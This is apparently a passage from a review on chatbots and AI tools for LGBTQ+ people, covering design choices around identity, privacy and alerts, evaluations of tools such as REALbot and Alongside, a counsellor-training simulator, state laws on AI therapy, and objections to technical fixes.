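Designers can use the same test to decide when a chatbot should use a person's identity. To avoid the unnecessary focus on identity that Callihoo and colleagues found, the chatbot could bring up the user's identity only when it would change the advice or the choice of resources, or when the user has asked about it. This rule would allow a warning about the school but not a theory about why a gay student is bad at maths.

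A harder case is another of the published conversations, in which a teenage girl asked whether it was all right to buy men's clothes and cut her hair short. ChatGPT said yes, and advised her to stay confident if people criticised her. Lissak and colleagues consider this advice dangerous without more context, and mention a woman in Israel whose brother murdered her in June 2023 because of her queer identity and appearance. But the girl hadn't said that she was gay, and many girls who want short hair risk no more than a rude remark. Asking each of them whether a relative might attack her would be alarming and presumptuous. Asking what people at home would think could reveal the rare dangerous case without troubling the others much.

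A chatbot can also help someone prepare for a conversation without telling them what to do. The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes a simulator in which users practise coming out, or standing up for LGBTQ+ people, with AI-generated characters. In an experiment with 307 people, not specifically young people, those who used one version reported more confidence and empathy immediately afterwards. This doesn't show that their real conversations went better. Designers could reduce the risk of false reassurance by having users practise responding to both kind and hostile reactions.

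### A system around the model

Lissak and colleagues also proposed a larger system that would combine an ordinary language model with separate software for understanding the user and checking replies. LGBTQ+ people and specialists would write and label reliable information and sample conversations, which developers would use to train the model and the added software.

| Function | What the system would do | What could go wrong |
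|---|---|---|
| Detect the need | Recognise an LGBTQ+ topic and a wish for information or support | It misses a hint, or labels someone who has disclosed nothing |
| Learn the context | Gather facts such as country, religion and family relationships | It presses for details the user isn't ready to give |
| Personalise | Find relevant material or add instructions for this user | It substitutes a stereotype of the user's group |
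| Check the reply | Test a draft for accuracy, safety and empathy | It approves a reply that only sounds kind |

The researchers didn't build this system, so there are no results. One advantage is that outside developers could add the detection and checking software without access to a model's internals. But the extra parts add cost and delay, and their errors accumulate. If each of the four functions worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work in about 66% of conversations.

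The final check seems most promising for narrow questions, because model judges have done badly on broad ones such as authenticity. Software could check whether a helpline operates in the user's country, or whether a draft recommends coming out to a parent whose views the user hasn't described. Lissak and colleagues expect that the separate detection and checking software could become unnecessary as models improve. Some recent models that write out their reasoning may already do some of this detection and checking, but nobody seems to have tested them against the blueprint.

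### Local resources

A chatbot can't recommend a local youth group without knowing where the user lives, and even then its information may be outdated. After the US government ended the LGBTQ+ youth option on its 988 crisis line in July 2025, models trained on older text could still recommend it.

Hobbs and colleagues propose that chatbots should keep directing users to sources that community members maintain. One way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. They also point to a proposed forum where transgender people would share their experiences of surgery and medical experts would add verified advice. Users could then see whether a statement came from a surgeon or from someone who had had the operation.

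Their more unusual example is SkoBot, a robot that the Anishinaabe inventor Danielle Boyer created in 2021 to help Indigenous young people learn their languages. It finds and plays recordings made by community volunteers rather than generating speech. A similar tool for LGBTQ+ people could play a lesbian's own account of coming out in a small town. It would be less flexible than a generative chatbot, since nobody may have recorded an answer to a particular question, and volunteers would have to keep contributing.

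### Useful context and a dangerous record

Facts about someone's family, religion and country can make advice safer, but they also make a leaked conversation more harmful. Designers can reduce this conflict by having the chatbot ask only for what it needs. To advise a girl about coming out to her brother, a chatbot needs to know whether he might hurt her, but not his name, her school or a settled label for her sexuality. For a legal question, the country or state is often enough.

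Users also need control over what the product keeps. The review of tools for LGBTQ+ youth describes workshops with 16 LGBTQ+ adults in Australia, aged 22 to 32. Participants wanted to choose what a mental health tool stored, update their gender and sexual identity over time, and withdraw data if their circumstances changed. This suggests that a chatbot should use a disclosed identity for the current conversation and ask before saving it. Users who decline will have to explain their identity again in later conversations.

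Neutral titles in the list of past chats would also reveal less to a parent who picks up an unlocked phone.

Alerts need the same care. A proposed chatbot for LGBTQ+ young people in India would notify parents, guardians or close friends when it detected high stress, although its designers hadn't consulted any users. Flourish is a text-message programme for LGBTQ+ teenagers who have been suicidal and have faced abuse online. Its team, by contrast, took precautions in its research to avoid outing participants to their parents. Of 20 young people asked, 19 preferred a fully or partly automated service, and most of them wanted one that could hand over to a human.

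### REALbot and other purpose-built tools

REALbot is a chatbot on Facebook and Instagram for LGBTQ+ teenagers in the rural United States. *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Bragazzi, Crapanzano and colleagues, 2023) reviewed it and six other tools for LGBTQ+ people or the counsellors who work with them. The review found that users rated such tools well, but that the content could be better and the conversations more engaging.

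In a 2023 study, 20 people aged 14 to 19 used REALbot for a week. They found it easy to use and acceptable, and they liked that it began by asking what name they preferred. They sent a median of 30 messages, but a few heavy users raised the average to 49. Their isolation, depressive symptoms and confidence in using social media didn't change significantly. REALbot may still have had an effect, because a before-and-after study with 20 people will often miss changes smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The study also had no comparison group, so even a clear improvement could have had another cause.

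A more recent pilot in South Africa used GPT-4 Turbo to teach problem-solving skills to 44 transgender women and men who have sex with men, all with mild to moderate depressive symptoms. Participants valued the privacy and lack of judgement but found the replies slow and repetitive, even though the tool was built for them. Most saw the chatbot as an addition to in-person counselling.

Involving users earlier may help with some faults. Fifteen LGBTQ+ teenagers worked on Roo, a sexual health chatbot from the US organisation Planned Parenthood. They found its tone clinical and its information for transgender people inadequate, and Planned Parenthood made changes in response. Nobody has yet compared a tool developed this way with one developed conventionally.

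The best trial in this area tested Purrble, a robot that helps people calm down but doesn't hold conversations. Researchers randomly assigned 153 LGBTQ+ young people in the UK who had thought about self-harm to a Purrble group or a control group. The Purrble group had less anxiety and depression and found it easier to manage their emotions, but there was no significant effect on self-harm. Because Purrble doesn't converse, the trial provides little evidence about chatbots, but it shows that randomized trials with these users are feasible.

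### The Alongside school programme

Alongside is a commercial wellbeing app for schools that combines a chatbot with videos, a journal and other activities. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it with students aged 10 to 18 at five schools in Texas and New Mexico. The students rated their distress on a 40-point scale when they registered, and again one and three months later.

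Among the 43 students with complete scores at one month, average distress fell from 14.3 to 12.4. At three months the change was no longer significant. But when the researchers adjusted for students' initial distress, they found that LGBTQ students had improved more than others by then (P = .04).

This result is fragile because the three-month sample contained only 15 LGBTQ students. It was also the only significant result among ten tests, which covered five characteristics (age, ethnicity, sex, school and LGBTQ identity) at two points in time. If none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Among students who started with high distress, LGBTQ students also improved more at both one and three months. This is slightly reassuring, but the analysis reuses some of the same students, and the one-month group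 had only 20 people.

The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the app caused any of the improvement. Some of the researchers worked for Alongside, which also collected the data. We can learn little from the study about products like ChatGPT, because at the time the app used generative AI only to write validating remarks, such as acknowledging that loneliness must be hard.

The app also created work for school staff. If it detects a possible risk and the student confirms the risk, it sends staff the worrying message. In one school, more than 36% of students reported thoughts of self-harm, and the counsellors couldn't keep up. Contacting the school may be safer than contacting a hostile parent, but the student still can't control who else learns what the message revealed.

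### Simulated callers for training counsellors

In 2021 the Trevor Project introduced the Crisis Contact Simulator, which uses a language model to let trainee counsellors practise by exchanging messages with a simulated young person. Bragazzi and colleagues say it is meant to give trainees experience with a range of characters who have different combinations of identities.

Using an unreliable model for training is much safer than having it support young people directly. An odd reply may briefly confuse a trainee, but young people who contact the charity still reach a human. Trainees can also practise at any hour, without a colleague to role-play with them.

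The simulator could still teach bad habits if its characters are stereotyped. When researchers had models play queer characters, the conversations kept turning to discrimination and family conflict. A trainee who had practised only with these characters might ask about a hostile father when the caller wanted to talk about a friend's death. Trainers could guard against this by including gay and trans characters whose crises have nothing to do with their identity. No published study seems to have compared how well counsellors support real callers with and without this training.

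### What the law allows

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Licensed therapists also can't let AI hold therapeutic conversations with their clients. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, so a chatbot can probably still teach a breathing exercise, but its maker can't sell it as an affirming therapist. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care.

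Two other state laws affect how designers handle personal disclosures and suicide risk. Utah limits when companies can sell or share what users tell mental health chatbots, which makes it somewhat safer for users to describe their families. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. A referral lets a closeted teenager get help without the company alerting his parents.

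General assistants don't usually present themselves as therapists, so rules about therapy may not cover the products that most people use for support. Other laws could make anonymous help harder to find. Hobbs and colleagues warn that age checks and social media restrictions for minors make it harder to take part in online communities without revealing who you are.

### The objection to technical fixes

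Ma and colleagues argue that better models can't solve a problem caused by stigma and a lack of human support. Hobbs and colleagues similarly call chatbots a "Band-Aid". Fewer generic replies would make chatbots a better second choice for someone who can't afford a therapist, but they wouldn't make therapy cheaper. A government or school might even use a good chatbot as an excuse to spend less on human support.

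Hobbs and colleagues accept that people are using chatbots now and that many of them can't wait for their families or health systems to change. They take an approach based on harm reduction, a term from drug policy for making a risky activity safer without first requiring people to stop. They want chatbots to seem less human and to connect users with outside help, while governments deal with the lack of money, information and support that leads people to chatbots.

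These positions are compatible, but they affect which improvements deserve priority. If the main problem is missing human support, a change that makes a chatbot more pleasant to confide in but sends fewer people to friends and organisations may leave users worse off. The "Guided Supporter" scores suggest this may have happened. Designers could count how often users contact a person or group after a conversation, but they would need to avoid tracking closeted people.

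Comparing chatbots with affordable human services would also help. Q Chat Space, for example, offers LGBTQ+ teenagers text chats with one another, led by trained adults. An early study found it feasible and acceptable, but nobody has compared such a service with an AI one. Until someone does, a school has little basis for replacing a counsellor with a chatbot. Doing so would also leave students who refuse to talk to a machine without the only help they were willing to use.
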